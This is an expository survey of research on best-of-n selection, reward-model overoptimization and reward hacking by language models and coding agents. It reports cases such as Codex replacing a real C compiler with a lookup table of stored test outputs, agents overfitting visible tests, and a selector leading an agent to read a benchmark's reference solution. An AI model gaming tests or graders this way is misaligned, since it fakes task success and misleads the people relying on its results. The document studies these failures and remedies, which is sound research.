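The alignment researcher Alex Turner accepts that maximizing a score over all possible plans is dangerous, but regards this as a fault of particular designs. In two essays from 2022, Turner discusses systems made of an *actor*, which looks for plans, and a *grader*, which scores them. An actor whose only goal is a high grade has an incentive to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

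Turner compares two imaginary schoolchildren. One cares only about doing what his mother would judge to be hard work. As he becomes more intelligent, he studies how she makes judgments and discovers that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted would earn a rating of 10 million in his model of her, instead of the usual 8 or 9. The other child cares about working hard. He also compares plans, but he considers only a few at a time and thinks about which ones are worth considering. He has no reason to look for a plan he would overrate, because following it would mean less hard work.

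The second child can still make mistakes. Turner concedes that the child might overrate a plan to let a friend operate on his brain to make him more diligent. But the child isn't looking for such mistakes and would want to avoid them.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds, and the AI comes to value what it understands as diamonds. If its idea of a diamond differs from the programmer's, what the AI considers a clever way to make diamonds will look to the programmer like exploiting a loophole. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing. Turner clarified that the objection was to systems whose main or only aim is a high grade, not to someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun.

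Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, agreed that agents may exploit a grader but asked how designers would give an AI the right values. If they mistakenly reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, it may learn to value pictures instead of diamonds. To avoid this, they would probably have to evaluate its plans accurately during training, and anyone who could do that could also build a good grader. Turner answered that values don't need to be perfect, because nothing in the agent is trying to exploit them. For example, someone whose taste for candy changes slightly still likes candy.

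Another commenter argued to Shah that Turner's preferred design needs only the AI's values to be right, while the alternative also needs a grader that the AI can't fool. Shah suspected that both were the same difficulty. The commenter found Turner's design more promising on balance but agreed that this wasn't obvious.

Wei Dai, an early writer on AI alignment, raised an objection more directly about wide search. He argued that people don't usually try to fool themselves, yet even their limited searching leads many to harmful ideologies, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner conceded that dangerous ideas might be more common than the essays had assumed, but did not think this undermined their main point.

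A best-of-n planner has no motives and picks an exploiting plan whenever one gets the top score. The np limit already explains why Turner's second child would be safer. If he compares five plans at a time, and one in a million of the plans he thinks of would fool him, he chooses such a plan at most once in 200,000 decisions. But he gives up most of the benefit of a wide search, so to do well he must think of good plans to begin with. Shah makes the related point that comparing only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety depends on where those plans came from.

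### The premises that matter most for safeguards

The conclusion about safeguards rests mainly on two premises, that some plans pass the check, defeat its purpose and outscore every honest plan, and that the search can reach them. If both hold, the argument needs no assumption about noise, heavy tails or the planner's motives. For example, the single waybill wins wide searches even though the formula estimates its savings correctly. If either premise fails, the winner's score may be far too high without the planner getting around a rule.

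The first premise is plausible wherever a rule is burdensome to obey and the check measures only a stand-in for what people want. Arbital points out that when a government bans a profitable practice, businesses very often switch to a close substitute that barely obeys the letter of the law. The premise is much weaker where the check measures exactly what people want, or where people can examine every possible plan.

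The second premise depends on the type of search. When candidates are independent, the np limit makes very rare plans unlikely to win. The limit doesn't cover a search that builds on its own results, so the argument about safeguards is much stronger for that kind of search.

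## Experiments with learned scorers

Developers usually train a second model to score a language model's answers, and rarely use a formula like the warehouse's. The second model is either a reward model or a *verifier*, which is trained on answers marked right or wrong. Both can score thousands of candidates with little compute, so researchers can increase the number of candidates step by step and check whether the top-scoring answers get better or worse.

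In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a learned verifier to choose among solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems that they compiled at OpenAI. According to *V-STaR* (2024), a language model wrote many solutions to each training problem, the researchers labeled each solution correct or incorrect, and they fine-tuned a language model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, the generator wrote many solutions and the verifier picked one. This raised accuracy considerably, but choosing among too many solutions lowered it again, which suggests that a large enough pool contained wrong solutions that the verifier overrated.

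### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring such a decline precisely would take far more human judgments than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they chose answers with the small models and scored the chosen answers with the gold model.

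The gold score rose at first and then fell as the search widened. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the results:

gain in gold score = d (α − β d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The KL divergence is the best-of-n expression given earlier, ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets how quickly selection helps at first, and β sets how much the scorer's errors reduce that benefit later. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran searches of up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well.

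According to the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the gain declines slowly past the peak. If the peak is at 100 candidates, a search with ten achieves 86% of the largest possible gain. A search with 1,000, ten times the best number, achieves 92%, and one with 60,000 achieves 56%. If the formula held that far, the gain would disappear at about 5 million candidates.

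Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, the answers were better from the start, but selection improved them less. The gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same.

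Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused this decline, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal failures, in which selection picks answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They expect the formula to fail if a future generator becomes able to manipulate its scorer deliberately.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a gold model called AlpacaRM. They trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, and in some runs added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among people. A 1.4-billion-parameter generator produced 12,600 answers to each prompt. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell as n grew. When a reward model disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best policy was to return a random answer.

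Their name for overoptimization in such searches is *inference-time reward hacking*, and they call the point where it begins the hacking threshold.

Both experiments mainly used small scorers, for which Gao and colleagues found the largest β. A gold model also can't reveal errors that it shares with the models trained on its labels, or cases where people's choices differ from what they want.

### When an answer key decides

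For many math and programming problems, an answer key or a set of tests can replace the gold model. Declines are much rarer in these experiments. Gui and colleagues used a public collection with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task, written by four language models from 2024. The five tasks were competition math, graduate-level science questions, multiple-choice questions on many subjects, short Python programs, and instructions that a program can check. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 task and reward model pairs.

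In 59 pairs, the four highest-scoring of the 32 answers to a prompt were right more often than the average answer. In six pairs, all involving the Python programs, they were right less often.

| Reward model | Chance that a correct program outscores a wrong one | Best search breadth | Fall in accuracy from there to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
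| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

The results in the table fit the rule that a second candidate helps only if a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. The two reward models above 50% do best with two candidates, and the four below 50% do best with one. The Eurus pair is the only one of the 65 with a statistically clear rise and fall. Nemotron, Starling and the larger InternLM2 model do clear harm from the second candidate onward, while the falls for Skywork and the smaller InternLM2 model may be due to chance.

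Four of the six reward models rank Python programs in the wrong order more often than not, so even a narrow search makes results worse. Most of these failures therefore don't come from a good scorer that goes wrong only at extreme scores. Neither size nor light tails prevented failure. The models that failed include Nemotron, the largest of the six at 340 billion parameters, and Starling 7B, whose scores on ordinary chat answers had looked close to normally distributed in Kwa and colleagues' tests.

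The same reward model could help with one generator and hurt with another. When Eurus scored programs by Llama 3 8B, the four it scored highest were 13 percentage points more likely to be correct than the average program. With programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were 12.7 points less likely to be correct than average, and accuracy was 17.8 points lower with 32 candidates than at the best search breadth. The other five failing reward models also did well with some generators and badly with others, so a developer can't find one safe search breadth for programming tasks and keep using it after changing the generator.

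Thirty-two candidates is a small number compared with the searches in earlier sections. In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues used one language model to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 GSM8K questions, then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received the question as well as the answer, none showed a clear decline.

One reward model, Tulu 3 8B, showed a clear decline on the competition problems when given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. The missing question alone does not seem to explain this, because the clear decline disappeared when the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with a fixed note. The answer-only version had also presented the answer as if the user had written it, and this change of format may have caused the failure. If so, a reward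 model that works well with hundreds of candidates can fail with a handful when given text in an unfamiliar layout.

Yano and colleagues searched much more widely, using a dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems came from math, formal proof and programming collections. The next table gives the accuracy of best-of-n under four reward models, first for all pairs and then for those the researchers classed as reward hacking.

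| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | Reward hacking, n = 32 | Reward hacking, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy rose at every step up to 8,192 candidates under all four reward models, but slowly. In many settings, the gap between the reward model and a perfect judge widened as the number of candidates grew.

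The reward hacking cases are defined as ones in which accuracy fell, so their figures show how far it can fall but not how often it does. Part of the steep drop may come from the size of the pool. A search with 8,192 draws from 10,000 answers usually finds the highest-scoring answer in the pool, so accuracy on a given problem depends largely on whether that one answer is right.

### Why accuracy kept rising

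These results look surprising because wrong answers usually had the wider spread of scores, which for normal distributions should put them on top once there are enough candidates. Yano and colleagues give score statistics for six reward models on three sets of answers. Correct answers had the higher average in all 18 combinations, but wrong answers had the wider spread in 16. In a separate count by problem, 71% of cases had both features, which together should make accuracy rise and then fall as candidates are added.

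Overall accuracy kept rising partly because the predicted turning point can require a very large number of candidates. With the Allen AI reward model on GSM8K, the averages differ by 1.28 and the standard deviations by about 0.53, so the simple formula for n* gives 18 candidates. With a Llama-based Skywork reward model on competition problems answered by a weaker generator, the averages differ by 6.4 and the standard deviations by about 0.45, so the formula gives more than 10^44 candidates, which is more than any search can generate.

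The shape of the distributions also matters, because a standard deviation counts very low scores as much as very high ones, but only high-scoring answers can be selected. On GSM8K, the wrong answers' scores extended further below the average than above it under all six reward models. Much of their extra spread therefore came from answers that the reward models rightly scored very low.

Normal distributions often described the scores poorly. When Yano and colleagues tested the scores of the weaker generator's wrong answers to competition problems, a normal distribution passed the test of fit 45% of the time for one reward model and only 9% of the time for another. Skewed distributions usually fitted better. A wider spread among wrong answers is a reason to check the highest scores, but it doesn't show that accuracy will drop at the numbers of candidates used in a real search.

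### What the winning answers look like

For the six failing pairs, Gui and colleagues compared the wrong programs that scored in the top eighth with the other wrong programs. About two-thirds of winners come from this top eighth when there are eight candidates, and nearly all do when there are 32. The features of the high-scoring wrong programs therefore show what kind of wrong program a wider search selects.

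The high-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer and had about three more lines. They were 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanatory text outside the code, but 13 points less likely to contain examples or checks of the program's results. They were also slightly more likely to be valid Python, to define the function the task asked for and to include a description of what the function does.

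The incorrect programs that outscored correct ones looked finished and well presented. A person skimming them might well have overrated them too. This comparison doesn't prove that the reward models responded to presentation, because longer programs may differ in other ways that affect the score. To test this, an experimenter would need to add explanatory text to the same program and see whether its score rose.

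The collection includes a deliberately crude scorer that rewards longer answers. Its top four answers were worse than average on all five tasks, and limiting its search clearly helped on three of them. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen models trained against a reward model write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. They suggest that a reward model can learn to favor length if longer answers happen to be better throughout its training data.

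But Tulu 3 8B failed in the opposite direction on competition problems. When it was given only the answers, the 1% it scored highest were about 3% shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to mark a final answer. The top 1% were more likely than the rest to mark a final answer and to be right when it was given the questions too. Penalizing length would not have revealed this change or its cause.

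### Choosing where to stop

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of candidates. To choose the cap well, a developer needs some answers whose true value is known. *HedgeTune*, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, works from a sample of answers that have both a score and a true value. It ranks them by score and looks for the n at which a slightly wider search would neither raise nor lower the winner's average true value. In the notation used earlier, where Q(u) is the average true value at rank u, this is the n that satisfies

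∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + n ln u) u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive when the rank u is above e^(−1/n) and negative when it is below, so for n = 100 the condition weighs roughly the top 1% of answers against the rest. The same approach can set the temperature for soft best-of-n or the average number of candidates for best-of-Poisson.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, after deliberately building a flaw into the scores. Within the top few percent of scores, a higher score meant a lower true value, and everywhere else the two were identical. When the flaw covered the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n once there were roughly 50 or more candidates. This shows that the method can correct a known kind of flaw, but it doesn't show that real reward models have that flaw.

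Gui and colleagues tested caps on the number of candidates, using prompts that had played no part in choosing the caps. They split each task's prompts in two. If the top four answers in one half were worse than average, they picked the best cap for that half, from 1 to 32 candidates, and applied it to the other half. Otherwise they kept all 32. On the six failing pairs, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. Across all 65 pairs, the average gain was 0.9 points because most pairs had no problem to fix.

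A version of soft best-of-n that used ranks instead of scores gained almost exactly as much on the six failing pairs. Four of those pairs did best with a single candidate, so their ideal cap is one, which means not using the reward model for selection at all. This prevents harm, but a developer who wants good programs would need a better scorer.

The experiments also compared ways to predict which pairs would benefit from a cap. The measure was the chance that a pair that needs a cap gets a higher risk rating than one that doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Checking the top four answers scored 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy, the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one, scored 0.972. In these data, a standard benchmark would have caught the failures nearly as well as a test designed for the top ranks.

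A scorer that ranks well overall can still fail when it selects from many candidates. In one of the paper's simulations, the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the true value of the top-scoring answer peaked at 32 candidates and fell sharply by 512. The scorer's errors in that simulation were largest for the worst answers. The real reward models that failed ranked poorly in general, so the experiment included no real scorer that ranked well overall and failed only at the top.

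Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that works without an answer key. During the search, it fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores so far and treats the curve with the higher average as the scores of correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule calculates n* and stops the search once it has passed n* candidates, but never before 32.

When 8,192 candidates were planned, the rule reduced computation by 21% to 32%. It changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points for the three Skywork models in the table and raised it by 0.7 points for the Allen AI model. In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9% for the smallest Skywork model and from 5.7% to 11.6% for the Allen AI model.

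These are large relative improvements, but most of the damage remained. Stopping the search at 32 candidates would have given accuracies of 15.8% and 19.0% in those cases. But stopping every search at 32 would have lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 6 points, because most problems benefited from a wider search. A rule that sees only the scores can't reliably tell these two kinds of problem apart, because wrong answers had the higher average score in about 11% of cases.

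### Pessimistic selection

Other methods still consider many candidates but trust the highest scores less. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) first ask how well any such method could do. They measure the scorer's quality by its average squared error over the generator's answers, written ε². This average can hide rare but serious errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer that is off by 0.02 on every answer looks excellent and has an ε² of 0.0004, but a scorer that is exactly right on 2,499 answers out of 2,500 and wrong by a full point on the other has the same ε².

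How much damage these errors can do depends on *coverage*, or how often the generator already produces the answers that people want. Huang and colleagues describe the target as a distribution π* of good answers and the generator as a distribution π, and define

C = average of π*(y)/π(y) over answers y drawn from π*

If the target is a random choice from the generator's best 1% of answers, each of those answers is 100 times as likely under the target as under the generator, so C is 100. A high C means the generator rarely produces what the target requires. They prove that no method that works by sampling and scoring answers can guarantee an average shortfall below ¼ √(C ε²). With an ε² of 0.0004 and targets with C up to 100, this limit is 0.05. A better scorer or generator lowers the limit, but drawing more candidates doesn't.

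Best-of-n matches the best possible guarantee only under strict conditions on coverage and with a well-chosen n, and its performance declines beyond a certain n. Huang and colleagues instead propose choosing a distribution of answers whose average score is high after subtracting a penalty proportional to the distribution's C. They call this *pessimism*, because the scorer is least reliable on answers that the generator rarely produces.

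Calculus shows that a penalty of βC/2 multiplies each answer's probability by (score − λ)/β and gives answers that score below the cutoff λ a probability of zero. The value of λ is set so that the probabilities add up to one. When scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as before. For a β of 0.1 the limit is 11, however many candidates the search compares. This resembles the quantilizer's guarantee, although here the probability still increases with the score.

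In tests on GSM8K with several generators and an open reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. With the pessimistic method, both accuracy and the average score rose and then leveled off. Huang and colleagues also found that the pessimistic method reached a higher peak than best-of-n in several cases.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, interpret those experiments differently. They point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly either achieved higher accuracy or needed fewer candidates. So the main practical advantage of pessimism is that a developer can generate too many candidates without losing accuracy, though they still have to tune β.

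Sriraman and Block also change the standard of success from average true value to *win rate*, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random proposal. They measure the scorer's error as the chance ε that it disagrees with the true ranking of two random answers. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. The error of best-of-n grows in proportion to nε, so its performance can still decline when n is too large.

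The win rate is a natural standard for chat answers, where people can say which of two they prefer but not by how much. It favors best-of-n because it ignores the size of a loss. A planner that picks a slightly better plan 95 times in 100 and a catastrophic one the other five times has a win rate of 95%, but the warehouse's managers would care about those five. The proof is also of little use for typical reward models, because if a scorer gets one pair in ten wrong, the error bound exceeds the range of the win rate at ten candidates.

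To prevent the decline, Sriraman and Block suggest returning a random answer from the top 1/M. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they derive it from a different starting point. Its error depends on Mε instead of nε. They still expect developers who can choose n well to prefer ordinary best-of-n, since both methods have one setting to tune.

Another proposal, Best-of-Tails (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), is meant to switch between bold and cautious selection automatically. According to Gui and colleagues, it estimates how heavy the upper tail of the scores is and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy, without needing an answer key. Yano and colleagues object that good answers can also produce a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues tested a related signal, the spread of the top scores, as a predictor of which searches needed a cap. It scored 0.355, on a scale where random guessing scores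 0.5. They did not test Best-of-Tails itself, because the public data lacked some of the information it requires.

*Ensembles* combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that an answer overrated by one won't be overrated by the others. Gui and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles reduced some overoptimization. According to the title of another paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". But the six reward models that failed on Python programs all tended to favor longer wrong programs with explanatory text around the code, so combining them would probably have left the same programs at the top.

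## Experiments with test suites and coding agents

The reward models that failed on Python programs scored each program from its text alone. A developer can instead run each candidate program on a set of tests and keep one that passes. A test suite doesn't reward length or neat presentation, but it covers only some of the inputs that the program will receive in use, so a wrong program can pass every test.

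### Drawing programs until one passes

In 2024, generating many programs and testing them looked like a cheap way for weaker models to match stronger ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, an open model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With five attempts per problem, the open model solved slightly more problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at about a fifth of the cost.

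High coverage is useful only if the planner can tell which answer is correct. On math word problems, which had no tests to run, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried picking the answer by majority vote and with reward models, but over that range the success rate of the method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For the bug reports, they used the project's own tests both to choose a program and to judge whether it was correct, so the experiment couldn't reveal wrong programs that pass.

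In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) chose programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They then measured true value with extended versions of the collections, which contain many more tests. A wrong program that passes the original tests is a *false positive*.

On a single problem, let c be the chance that a random program is correct and f the chance that it is wrong but passes. If every correct program passes, and the planner draws up to n programs and returns the first that passes, then

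chance of returning a correct program = c/(c + f) × (1 − (1 − c − f)^n)

The second factor is the chance that at least one program passes, and it approaches 1 as n grows. The first factor doesn't depend on n, so accuracy can't exceed it however large n gets. In the earlier example of tied scores, where c was 2% and f was 1%, this limit is two-thirds.

This ceiling limits how far a weak model can catch up. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had higher rates of false positives, which are programs that pass the tests but are wrong. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, and a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, drawing more programs will not bring the weak model up to the strong model's accuracy. Several of the models they tested could not match GPT-4o for this reason. Exercises with poor tests caused most of the effect.

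Across many problems, the share of passing programs that are false positives rises with the number of draws, n, even though it stays the same on any single problem. A planner solves the easy problems in the first few draws, and false positives are more likely on the problems that remain.

Suppose half the problems are easy, with c at 60% and f at 1%, and half are hard, with c at 0.2% and f at 0.6%. In the last column of the table, a correct program scores 1, a wrong one scores −4, and a problem where nothing passes scores 0.

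| Candidates (n) | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Average value per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.8% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.0% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 50% | 3.7% | 0.35 |
| 100 | 56% | 22% | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 38% | −0.92 |

The planner solves more problems with each increase in the number of draws, so wider search would never hurt if a wrong program did no more harm than no program. When a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, four draws are best. Stroebl and colleagues found similar results with real models. At the same ratio, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. At lower ratios, the best number varied more because the share of false positives rose steeply with the number of draws for some models and slowly for others. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

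Most of the false positives they read were ordinary mistakes. One program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers. Another failed on an empty list. These programs count as exploiting plans, although nothing suggests the models were aiming for gaps in the tests.

### Agents that revise their own programs

Coding agents can write much larger programs than these exercises require, and they repeatedly run the tests and revise the code. *SpecBench* gives them 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, each of which covers one feature. The held-out tests combine features. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test may require all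 three in one query.

The specification requires every combination that the held-out tests check, and each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets of tests. The benchmark measures the *gap*, which is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of held-out tests passed.

An outer search decides which version of the program the agent works on next. The researchers compared three such searches. AIDE keeps a tree of versions and expands the one with the highest visible score. Linear always revises the latest version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single line of revisions but returns the version with the highest visible score.

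Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, while held-out scores varied widely. The gap between the two was 43 to 48 points for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, under all three searches. With OpenAI's Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out scores and Autoresearch the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, AIDE had the largest gap. Overall, the choice of search mattered less than the model's capability. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although no gap reached zero.

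Longer programs also had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short tasks also had large gaps.

*SpecBench* tracked the gap at every step of the search and found no reliable decline, which would be expected if agents started with fragile programs and gradually made them sound. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout. It grew late in the search for Codex and Claude Code and changed little for Autoresearch. The gap among the worst tenth of runs stayed large and often grew.

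As in the warehouse example, a growing gap between the visible and held-out scores doesn't show that the true value is falling, because the held-out score may be rising more slowly. Some of the gap would exist even without any search, since a half-finished program usually handles single features better than combinations of them.

An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix to *SpecBench*, measured the effect of a longer search more directly. Agents rewrote small programs for graphics chips to make them faster. The visible measure was the speed of each program on its own, and the held-out measure was the speed of training an AI model with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the held-out one. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. The researchers think agents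 find most of the genuine improvements in the first steps, then increasingly select changes that help only the visible measure.

In another experiment, the agent reviewed its own history for signs of this problem whenever its visible score improved. On the graphics programs, the share of runs that improved the visible measure without improving the real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of algorithm contests, the same review raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

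### A compiler that looked up its answers

One *SpecBench* task asks for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. In one run that paired Codex with AIDE, the search produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

Later in the same run, Codex put the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine, recorded what each program printed, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" recognized each test program by a digital fingerprint and produced the stored output, but it contained nothing that could translate C code. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE ranks versions by visible score, so it kept the table instead of the real compiler.

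In this case the gap grew from 10 points to 97, a different kind of program ranked first, and the true value fell from 43% to 0%. A search that stopped earlier would have returned a working but incomplete compiler.

The table scored highest because the best honest program was only half finished. A complete compiler would have outscored it by passing every visible test, as the reference program does. In the warehouse example, by contrast, the single waybill outscores every honest plan. A flaw that outscores only unfinished work is dangerous when honest work is hard to finish, which may be one reason the gaps were largest on long tasks and with weak models.

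Deliberate exploits like this one were rare. *SpecBench* sorted the finished programs by kind, and most failures were programs whose parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that shared no record of the columns, so a query that grouped rows by a column from a joined table failed. The agent had built each feature to pass its own test, and no visible test required the features to work together.

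The researchers added visible tests that combined features and left the held-out tests unchanged. The gap on one database task dropped from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Their explanation is that more tests help when the agent can build the combinations but has had no reason to. When the combinations are too difficult, extra tests add targets without making the program easier to write.

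### Selection that didn't increase cheating

Two later experiments found no increase in cheating when a planner chose among alternatives. In Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, one language model proposed four or eight possible next actions at every turn of an agent's work, and a second, more capable model picked the one most likely to make genuine progress. The agent then carried out that action. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a collection of 89 jobs that an agent does by typing commands.

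With Qwen3.6-35B proposing the actions, the share of runs that passed rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four actions per turn and 55.2% with eight. With the stronger K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. The agents also needed 40% to 50% fewer turns.

A version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then inspected all 2,300 passing runs for cheating, such as editing the tests or copying a published solution. It flagged 17 runs, or 0.9% of those without selection and 0.7% of those with it. Four of the flagged runs came from the baseline without selection, nine from selecting among four actions per turn, and four from selecting among eight. With so few flagged runs in the baseline, the experiment can't rule out that selection doubled the rate, but it does rule out a takeover by exploiting plans like the one in the wide searches described earlier. The inspection didn't cover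 failed runs, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the two models that picked actions, so it might overlook the same things when inspecting them.

In one run, the selector itself led the agent to cheat. The task was ambiguous, and the selector chose an action that looked for the benchmark's source code, reasoning that the code probably defined the expected answer. It kept choosing similar actions until the agent had read the reference solution.

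The other experiment searched over agents instead of programs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system from Weco AI, the company behind *SpecBench*. The system rewrites the code of a research agent, runs each new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the version if its grade is higher than the current best. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

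Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on speeding up programs for graphics chips, a kind of task that the grading had not included. They counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster by itself but showed no matching gain as part of a larger training job. The original agent did this in 55% of cases, the best agent from the first half of the search in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years did so in 39%.

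The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of only nine cases out of 38, and all of it comes from a single search. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites were responsible. One possible cause is a standing instruction in the final agent's prompts that private data decides the final score and that the agent should prefer approaches that generalize. A new rule that penalized suspiciously high scores was not the cause, since it never changed which program the agent chose.

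These results differ from the compiler case mainly in the selection criterion. AIDE ranked programs by the same visible tests that the agent was trying to pass, so a program that exploited the tests rose in the ranking. In the agent search, each agent worked toward a visible score, but its grade came from private data. An agent that overfitted to its visible score would get a low grade, so selection worked against overfitting.

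In the Terminal-Bench experiment, the selector read each action before the agent ran it and had no access to the final test results. Selecting at every turn can make a rare sequence of actions much more likely, but only if the selector favors the steps that lead to it. This selector usually chose editing files and running tests over looking around, and it avoided repeating failed commands.

The amount of searching and the models also differed. Each choice was among only four or eight actions, and the two models that proposed them rarely cheated to begin with. These models also solved half to three-quarters of the tasks honestly, so there was less to gain from a shortcut than with the C compiler. None of these experiments changed the scorer while keeping the tasks, the models and the amount of searching the same, so they can't show how much each difference mattered.

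### Held-out tests as a remedy

Tests hidden from the agent immediately exposed the lookup table. How well such tests work in general depends on how they differ from the visible ones.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where cheating was easy. They held back a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. On problems with clear requirements, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

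The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a program that passed both the visible and held-out tests by relying on a pattern in them, without solving the general problem. The held-out tests had the same pattern because they were a random sample of the same tests. *SpecBench*'s held-out tests are more demanding because they use the program differently from the visible ones.

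Even a thorough test suite can leave out a whole part of the job. *SpecBench* also ran its compiler tests on a 186,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The project's target was a standard collection of over 900 C programs, and the compiler handled all of them. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This 14.5-point gap is far smaller than the median of 55 points for agents working alone under AIDE. Nearly all of the compiler's failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that define a variable twice. The standard collection contains only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

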